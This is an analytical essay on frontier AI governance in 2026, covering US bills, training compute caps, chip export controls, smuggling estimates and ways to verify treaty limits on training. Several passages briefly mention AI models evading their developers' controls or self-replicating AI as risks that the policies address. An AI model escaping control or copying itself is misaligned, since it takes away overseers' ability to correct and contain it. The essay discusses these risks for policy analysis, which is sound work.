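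In practice, the government has been much less permissive than the order. In the same month, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. In July, two people familiar with the matter told the broadcaster CNBC that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished version of CNBC's story, includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases, but it also reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6.

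Outsiders cannot easily settle who is right, because the rules are secret. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covers. A developer that does not know whether a rule applies to it will probably ask officials first. This gives officials much of the power of a licensing body, but without published criteria or a right of appeal.

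The White House calls the accord of 29 September a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. On 3 December, officials and company leaders set the first deadlines for the nonbinding accord's four goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Developers are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and dates for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

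The White House does not formally require approval for a frontier model, but a large American developer would be rash to release one against the administration's wishes, since export controls can take it off the market. Neither the order nor the accord limits training. A developer can train a model more dangerous than any now in use and run it internally, and although an auditor would be watching, nobody would have the legal power to forbid it.

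### The bills before Congress

Congress has moved from voluntary promises towards binding rules within six months. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large frontier developers to write and carry out plans to manage risks before they released new models, and to report critical incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden for three years state laws on developing AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

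FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft defined a frontier model much as the states do, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, the penalty for an entire 90-day training run would be $90 million, less than the cost of the chips for the example run.

On 23 July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary at the time, described seven weeks from draft to bill as remarkably fast for Congress. The Senate negotiated separately. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft reported in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws.

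Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of allied advocacy groups sent Senate leaders a list of minimum demands. They asked for safety standards set by the government rather than by the companies, mandatory independent audits, and federal rules that leave states free to go further. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

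By December, three serious bills shared a basic design in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer, and find the revised FRONTIER Act, now Trahan's alone, the least prescriptive. Under it, independent organisations would test the models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards and so does not meet the first of the coalition's demands.

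The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. His office presented it as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", in a statement distributed by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. But the licence would apply only to release, so Anthropic would not have needed approval for any of the three internal models in its charts while it kept them internal.

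The SAFE AI Act would come much closer to controlling training. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before developers deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. This liability would raise h, the developer's own share of the damage, in the inequality for the alignment tax.

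Beyond testing, the draft would let CAISI make developers accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and keep a specified level of human oversight, according to Hashim and colleagues. Compute is an input, so CAISI could limit the size of training runs without returning to Congress. The newsletter adds that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors, promises that the law will adapt as the technology changes and will be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

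The bill's main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, it would fall about thirtyfold in 18 months, so a training run that needs 39,000 H100s when the bill passes would need about 1,200 when the rules begin.

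Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Superintelligence Act, announced on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also require permits for advanced AI development. Nobody can test a system for superintelligence before it exists, so enforcing the ban would depend mostly on the permits. An official would have to judge whether a planned training run might produce something that the law forbids.

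A draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers, and that Politico published in October, is at the other extreme. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

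Anthropic described the draft as sensible policy that it had advocated since June. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The word "imminent" supports this criticism. If evaluators thought a new model had a 5 per cent chance of escaping control within the next two years, most people would want somebody to be able to stop it, but a court might well decide that the danger was not imminent.

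| Proposal | Who oversees developers | What the government could stop | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator and independent testers | A dangerous model | No direct limit |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator and independent testers | Any release without approval | No direct limit |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | A model that fails government standards | Possible limits on inputs or growth |
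| Ban Superintelligence Act | New federal department | Superintelligence, permanently | Permits for advanced development |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | A model posing an imminent, very large risk | No direct limit |

None of these proposals had become law by early December.

### How large a run to allow

A cap would avoid case-by-case judgement by using a single number to decide who may train. Published proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference, mainly because the caps are meant to serve different purposes.

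The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets the lowest limit on training. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also prohibit using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, because otherwise someone could make a strong open-weight model stronger. Smaller runs down to 10^22 FLOP would be legal, but developers would have to declare them and accept monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

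The treaty would also regulate chips and research. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how it was used. A developer with 16 H100s would need about five years to finish a 10^24 FLOP training run, so a small unregistered cluster would not help much in breaking the limit. The parties would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and a technical body could revise the thresholds.

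The ban on research exists because a fixed cap weakens over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, after t years a cap of C allows capabilities that would have taken C × r^t at the start. The table applies this formula to the main proposals. The last two columns show how long it would take before a run at the cap could match today's example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

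| Cap (FLOP) | Proposed by | H100s needed for 90 days | At a 3-fold yearly fall | At a 10-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 320 | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,200 | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^27 | Miotti; Aguirre | 320,000 | Already allowed | Already allowed |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last for decades, but if algorithms kept improving, models trained within even their strict limit would reach today's frontier in a few years. Their cap therefore depends on the research ban. The ban is much more intrusive than a limit on large data centres, because a small team can improve algorithms with modest equipment.

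*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for dangerous training, with a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Enforcement would rely on licences, chip tracking and limits built into the chips. The European threshold is the same, but crossing it only brings duties, whereas this cap would forbid the run. It would have banned GPT-4, which used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but allowed Kimi K2.5, which used 5.8 × 10^24 and beat Grok 4 early in 2026. A cap at this level would stop the largest companies from scaling up, but it would not hold capability at its 2023 level.

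Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, propose the highest caps. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that AI becomes uncontrollable when it combines high intelligence, broad generality and autonomy. He wants to prevent that combination while still allowing powerful tools, so he would limit training to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a system runs to 10^20 operations per second.

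A cap of 10^27 FLOP is easier for companies to accept because it takes nothing away from them at first. It would allow a training run more than eight times the size of the example, costing $1 billion to $2 billion in chip rental. Even Grok 4, speculatively estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have been legal. The reasoning implies that superintelligence needs considerably more compute than anyone has used. That is less plausible now than when leading companies got ahead mainly by enlarging pretraining, because most of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 have taken less than 10^26 FLOP. If better algorithms can produce a dangerous system with a tenth of the permitted compute, the cap offers no protection. Aguirre's limit on running speed would still help somewhat by restricting how fast such a system could work.

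### Whether compute is a good measure

All these rules assume that a larger run means a more dangerous model. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, challenged this assumption in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that the compute thresholds governments had designed were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

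Hooker first notes that small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers can also improve a finished model with better data, longer reasoning or access to tools, none of which adds much to its training compute. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, but they may not forecast when it will be able to design a pathogen. A government that sets a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is therefore guessing, and Hooker complains that governments have given little justification for their numbers.

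She also objects that FLOP are harder to count than they seem. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a student with another 2 × 10^25. The student exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the teacher's training counts too. The European Act tries to address this by counting work such as generating synthetic data, but every such rule gives developers a reason to rearrange their training so that less of it counts.

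Events since 2024 have strengthened her case. California's law was written to cover models like Anthropic's, but if Anthropic's statement about the compute used for its 2026 models includes everything that California counts, most of those models don't meet the law's definition of a frontier model.

The usual reply is that a threshold should be only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is a crude sign of risk but has practical advantages over the alternatives. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, the figure is easy to calculate, and nearly all small companies and universities fall below the threshold. Regulators can then examine the few remaining models more closely and use tests to decide what precautions each one needs. The European Act broadly follows this design, since developers can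 contest the presumption and the Commission can add models to the list.

This answers Hooker for reporting and testing. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer wastes some time on paperwork, and a regulator can correct the number if dangerous models start to fall below it. The reply is much weaker for a cap, where the threshold is the final decision and so blocks harmless runs above it and allows dangerous ones below it. A training licence is in between, because compute can determine who has to apply, but somebody still has to judge the application on other grounds.

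Hooker suggests thresholds that move with the technology, such as one that covers a set percentage of the largest models each year. This would suit a filter, whose threshold should rise as ordinary models grow so that it doesn't eventually cover much of the industry. A cap meant to hold capability steady has to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 the next year and 10^23 the year after, when it would affect developers with only about 30 H100s.

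Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that rules should instead apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, whatever the size of any single model. This would cover Anthropic, as well as trial runs and internal models that a threshold for one training run leaves out, but it would miss a developer that copied the leaders cheaply. The White House framework appears to use capability itself. The Center for American Progress quotes a description of the models concerned as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Capability is closer to what matters than a count of operations, but officials can assess it only in a model that already exists, so they cannot use it to decide who may begin training.

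### Constitutional objections to licensing

In the United States, a licensing requirement for AI would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which requires people to get official permission before they publish something. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act quickly and must go to court to prove that a restriction is lawful. An AI regulator that could delay a release for months, or refuse one under vague criteria such as "unacceptably dangerous", would be open to challenge if courts treated a model as speech.

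The closest precedent comes from the old export controls on encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government said he needed a licence. In 1999, a panel of federal appeal judges found the rule an unlawful prior restraint, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeal court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than the ideas it expresses.

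Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. People don't read weights to learn what their author thinks, and the government would restrict them because of what a computer can do with them. Still, releasing an open-weight model is a form of publishing, and a rule that forbids it without approval looks much like the one Bernstein fought. The MONITOR Act would raise this problem directly.

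A training licence may be easier to defend under the First Amendment, even though it is the stricter rule. Training is an industrial process that communicates nothing while it runs, and a government can regulate a data centre as it regulates a chemical plant. Developers could object that the First Amendment also restricts government control over the means of speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, and developers could argue that compute plays the same role for AI models. The government could answer that its limit does not depend on a model's output, and that preventing a catastrophe is among the strongest public interests. No court has decided whether the First Amendment allows limits on frontier training.

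The executive branch may also lack the authority to decide who may build frontier AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required a clear instruction from Congress before an agency settles a matter of great economic and political importance, and this is surely such a matter. A president could hardly find that instruction in general laws on exports or defence production, and the June order expressly disclaims any power to license. The administration's informal system may escape judicial review for a while because companies that want its goodwill rarely sue it. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that gives future administrations too much leverage over developers. An act of Congress would remove the doubt about authority but not the doubt about speech.

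The research ban in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is the proposal in this debate most open to constitutional challenge. A paper on a more efficient way to train a model is speech, and a treaty cannot override the First Amendment. The government has one precedent for such a ban, and it is weak. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, relying on a law that treats nuclear weapon designs as secret. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed much the same information.

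## Enforcing limits across borders

American law can bind Anthropic or OpenAI but not a developer in China, and an unaligned system trained there could do as much harm as one trained in California. For premise 4 to hold worldwide, an authority would have to keep compute from actors who reject its limits. The United States has attempted this since October 2022 through export controls on AI chips, aimed mainly at China, which are the largest test so far of whether such a limit works.

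### American chip controls on China

A company that wants to send advanced AI chips to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department, but the rules on which chips qualify have changed often. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and a law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), record these main steps:

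| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips going to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that cover more chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covers some model weights |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
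| July 2025 | The United States allows H20 sales again, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres anywhere that provide significant compute to Chinese companies |

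The November rule is aimed at rented chips. In April, according to Epoch AI, it was still generally legal for Chinese customers to use restricted chips in data centres outside China. The new rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In 90 days, that many could perform about 2 per cent of the example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers renting far below frontier scale. Linked data centres count as one. According to Morrison Foerster, the government also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears buyers there will pass them on. It formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the part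 on model weights.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop others from exploiting sensitive technology in ways that threaten American security. Its stated mission includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". The controls apply to Chinese developers no matter how careful they are, but do not limit what American companies may train. Allowing H200 sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds makes sense as trade policy but would be an odd exception to a safety limit. The controls therefore test whether a government can withhold compute from a rival, but provide little evidence about whether doing so makes AI safer.

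### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which by the end of 2025 alleged that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had gone missing or been diverted. Epoch AI reduced this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it for undetected cases, assuming that reporters and officials find between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling. This method gave 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of resellers in China by the volume each handles, and gave 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

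Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through universities and others through South-East Asia. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China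 illegally in 2024 and made up about a tenth (range 1 to 40 per cent) of the training compute it acquired that year.

Smuggling grew in 2025 partly because the rules became stricter. China had legally bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before the April restriction cut off legal sales and buyers turned to the black market.

### Chinese production and training capacity

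China has been less successful at replacing foreign chips with its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The controls on memory and chip-making equipment seem to have held better than those on finished chips, which is plausible because a box of processors is much easier to smuggle than a 180-tonne lithography machine.

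Strict controls can also lead a rival to build its own industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export limits speed up innovation in the target country, while lax ones encourage evasion. China's restriction on H20 imports in 2025 may reflect a wish to protect demand for Chinese chips.

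Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips as well as those bought legally or made in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips rented abroad and estimates 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of a world total of about 20 million. Those 2.8 million could support about 70 simultaneous runs of the example's size. The smuggled chips alone could support 17, or seven at the low end of the smuggling estimate.

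No single Chinese developer has all these chips, and many of the chips are being used to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, a large data centre Huawei built in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. The controls have probably helped to keep China well behind the United States in total compute, which matters in a race to the frontier, but China still has enough for a frontier-sized run. Losing 3 per cent of the world's chips to smugglers hardly affects a large American lead, but under a worldwide cap on training the same loss could allow several forbidden runs.

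Chatham House argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Preventing every dangerous training run would require China to agree to the limit, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

### Declaring chips and finding the rest

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's chips really did the work it declares and that this work complies with the rules. They must also confirm that the state is not doing undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones.

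Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, each party would declare its AI chips and move all but the smallest clusters into registered data centres, where inspectors could watch them. Existing chips would be harder to include than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest could also be traced, but that on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for about 25 training runs of the example's size.

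Satellites could find the largest hidden sites. A data centre with about 10,000 H100s draws some 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. An image classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, and their electricity use is unremarkable. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if a state deliberately hid it. They caution that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

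Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. With 10,000 H100s, the example run would take nearly a year, during which a defector or a spy might reveal the site. But if the cap were 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed it in a month. A low cap protects against algorithmic progress for longer, but it is much harder to verify.

### Confirming where chips are

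A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. H100 chips already have security features that could support such a check.

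Inspectors can also use a video link to direct someone with a camera through a data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as relatively established but fairly invasive. It recommends using export controls to test ways of checking where chips are, who is using them and what for, since a later agreement on AI could use the same methods. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on exported chips.

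A chip's location does not reveal what the chip is computing. A chip could be in the registered building in Singapore where its owner said it would be and still be training a forbidden model.

### Telling training from inference

Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that it did so with 95 per cent accuracy in one test. But if forbidden training is rare, most of the jobs it flags will be innocent. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 large jobs are forbidden training and that the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 50 innocent ones. Researchers have also not systematically tested how well it works when someone disguises the job.

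A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. During a declared training run, the chips save copies of the model's parameters at intervals. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the copy saved at the end. If 5 per cent of all intervals are false, checking 60 random intervals will find at least one false interval about 95 per cent of the time.

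This confirms what a developer has declared, but not that its chips did nothing else. Inspectors would therefore compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP if they run at 30 per cent of their peak speed and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50 per cent. The difference is larger than the whole example run. Unless inspectors know how efficiently an honest developer would use the hardware, a secret run could look like ordinary inefficiency. Baker and colleagues list estimating this efficiency among the unsolved research problems.

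They propose six ways of checking compliance, which they call layers. If fully developed, each layer could provide evidence largely independently of the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected records of their work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
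| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | They may fail if few people know and all are loyal |
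| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another's AI projects | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Several weak layers could together provide strong evidence. If each of the six had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it 1.6 per cent of the time, and the three that rely on people would all miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. But those three might well fail together, because members of a small, loyal team would not blow the whistle and would tell inspectors the same false story.

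### What works now

An agreement signed in December 2026 would have to rely mostly on people. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and similar measures could provide some assurance with little preparation, but expect that states could get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. Inspections, cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and analysis of trade data work now. Location checks and chip registries need engineering but no scientific breakthrough. Counters that measure computation on the chip, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and remote off-switches for chips still need research, and they include the mechanisms a treaty needs most.

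*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, the lowest published estimate, the example run would need fewer than 100 H100s after five and a half years, the shortest total in that timeline. Inspectors could then measure the use of large clusters accurately, but a run of that capability would no longer need one. A limit on research might slow this decline, but it would also have to be enforced.

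Some research puts the checks outside the chips, which avoids waiting for new ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on the idea of network taps and seeks to record all data entering and leaving a cluster, without requiring rivals to trust the same processor.

Any device in a rival's data centre has to withstand tampering. Ansari thinks a state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protections on individual chips, but not on thousands of them at a reasonable cost. Secret changes during manufacturing would be more dangerous, because they could affect every chip in a production run. The survey recommends making tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, instead of trying to make it impossible.

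Remote off-switches also face the political objection that few governments would accept hardware that Washington could turn off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no such power over reactors. One proposal would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Verifying limits on research

Research on algorithms needs far less hardware than frontier training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

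He would therefore watch the researchers, who he thinks probably number in the tens of thousands. His 28 mechanisms include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, and auditors stationed inside AI companies. Most of these have precedents. The American securities regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, and the country's nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, although none has ever used this right.

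Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain in efficiency that takes two years at Epoch AI's best-guess rate would take 20 years at a tenth of the effort. A low cap would then stay effective for much longer, but the estimate is speculative and assumes that people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project could run many copies of one system, leaving few researchers to interview.

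### When a state breaks the rules

Once verification reveals a violation, somebody still has to respond to it. Barnett suggests economic pressure and, in extreme cases, military force against AI development. Sanctions could hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. A limit would be harder to enforce against the United States, where 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up. If the United States broke the agreement, China would probably respond mainly by resuming its own training, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

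### Which losses of control are hard to reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still stop frontier training if they decided to a few years from now. He considers a regime based on the treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Barnett proposes limiting training because a dangerous model is hard to control once it exists. The weights of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. A government might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Inspectors would then have to monitor every cluster that could run the model, and a few chips might be enough to run it. He also counts a model as dangerous if it could greatly speed up AI research or if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe. Governments would therefore have to intervene before anyone trained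 a system that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

He describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Untracked existing chips | Tampering with monitoring devices |
| New kinds of AI and greater use of inference | Untracked chip production | Political influence of AI companies |
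| Training a dangerous model | Training spread over many sites | States' refusal to accept inspection |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Failed limits on research | Weak deterrence |
| Releasing AI that can survive and copy itself without people | Society's dependence on AI | |
| | Geopolitical change | |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and some losses may matter less over time. For example, smuggled chips eventually wear out, so a country that stopped receiving new ones would slowly lose its hidden computing capacity. Published weights and algorithms do not wear out, which supports his view that these losses are the most permanent.

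### The cost of acting on a mistaken forecast

Barnett advises governments to act early because there may be no warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before training a model, what it will be able to do. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, pay for better monitoring, open talks with China and make developers report their models' capabilities. These steps would make a halt possible later without starting one now.

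Whether this is good advice depends on what each step costs if the danger never comes. Let q be the probability that governments will one day want to stop frontier training, d the amount by which a step taken now raises their chance of being able to, and V the value of being able to. The step is worth its cost c if

q × d × V > c

If q is 10 per cent, d is 10 percentage points and V is $1 trillion, the step is worth up to $10 billion. That would easily justify a $1 million network for checking locations, even if the forecast is badly wrong. It probably wouldn't justify an immediate halt, since five technology companies alone spent more than $400 billion in 2025, according to ABC News, much of it on equipment for AI. With a 50 per cent chance of needing the option and a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, the formula would justify spending up to $5 trillion. These figures are invented, but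 they show that a forecast has to be much more reliable to justify a halt than a chip registry.

OpenAI misjudged the risk of GPT-2 in February 2019, when it withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If governments had permanently capped training at GPT-2's level, they would have prevented nearly everything useful that language models have done since. A chip registry started that year, however, would have cost little and would be useful now. The absence of clear warning signs was as good an argument for acting in 2019 as it is today, so it cannot by itself justify measures that would sacrifice large benefits.

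Some of Barnett's less demanding steps also have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. He would limit direct chip sales to small buyers and have them use cloud services instead, which would make them dependent on a few large companies. He would also require chips to prove their location to work, which many states would resent. If strict controls led China to build a complete supply chain of its own, production would become less concentrated and harder to track, one of the losses Barnett wants to prevent. The case for early action is strongest for measures that would be useful under many forecasts and give other countries little reason to escape them.

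### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Barnett would build an agreement around the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. The November chip rule came out the week Trump was due to visit China, while his administration was divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. BIS says the United States wants the world to adopt its AI technology for legitimate purposes while keeping sensitive technology from countries that might threaten it. This policy is based on continued competition and gives China little reason to believe an American proposal for limits would be about safety.

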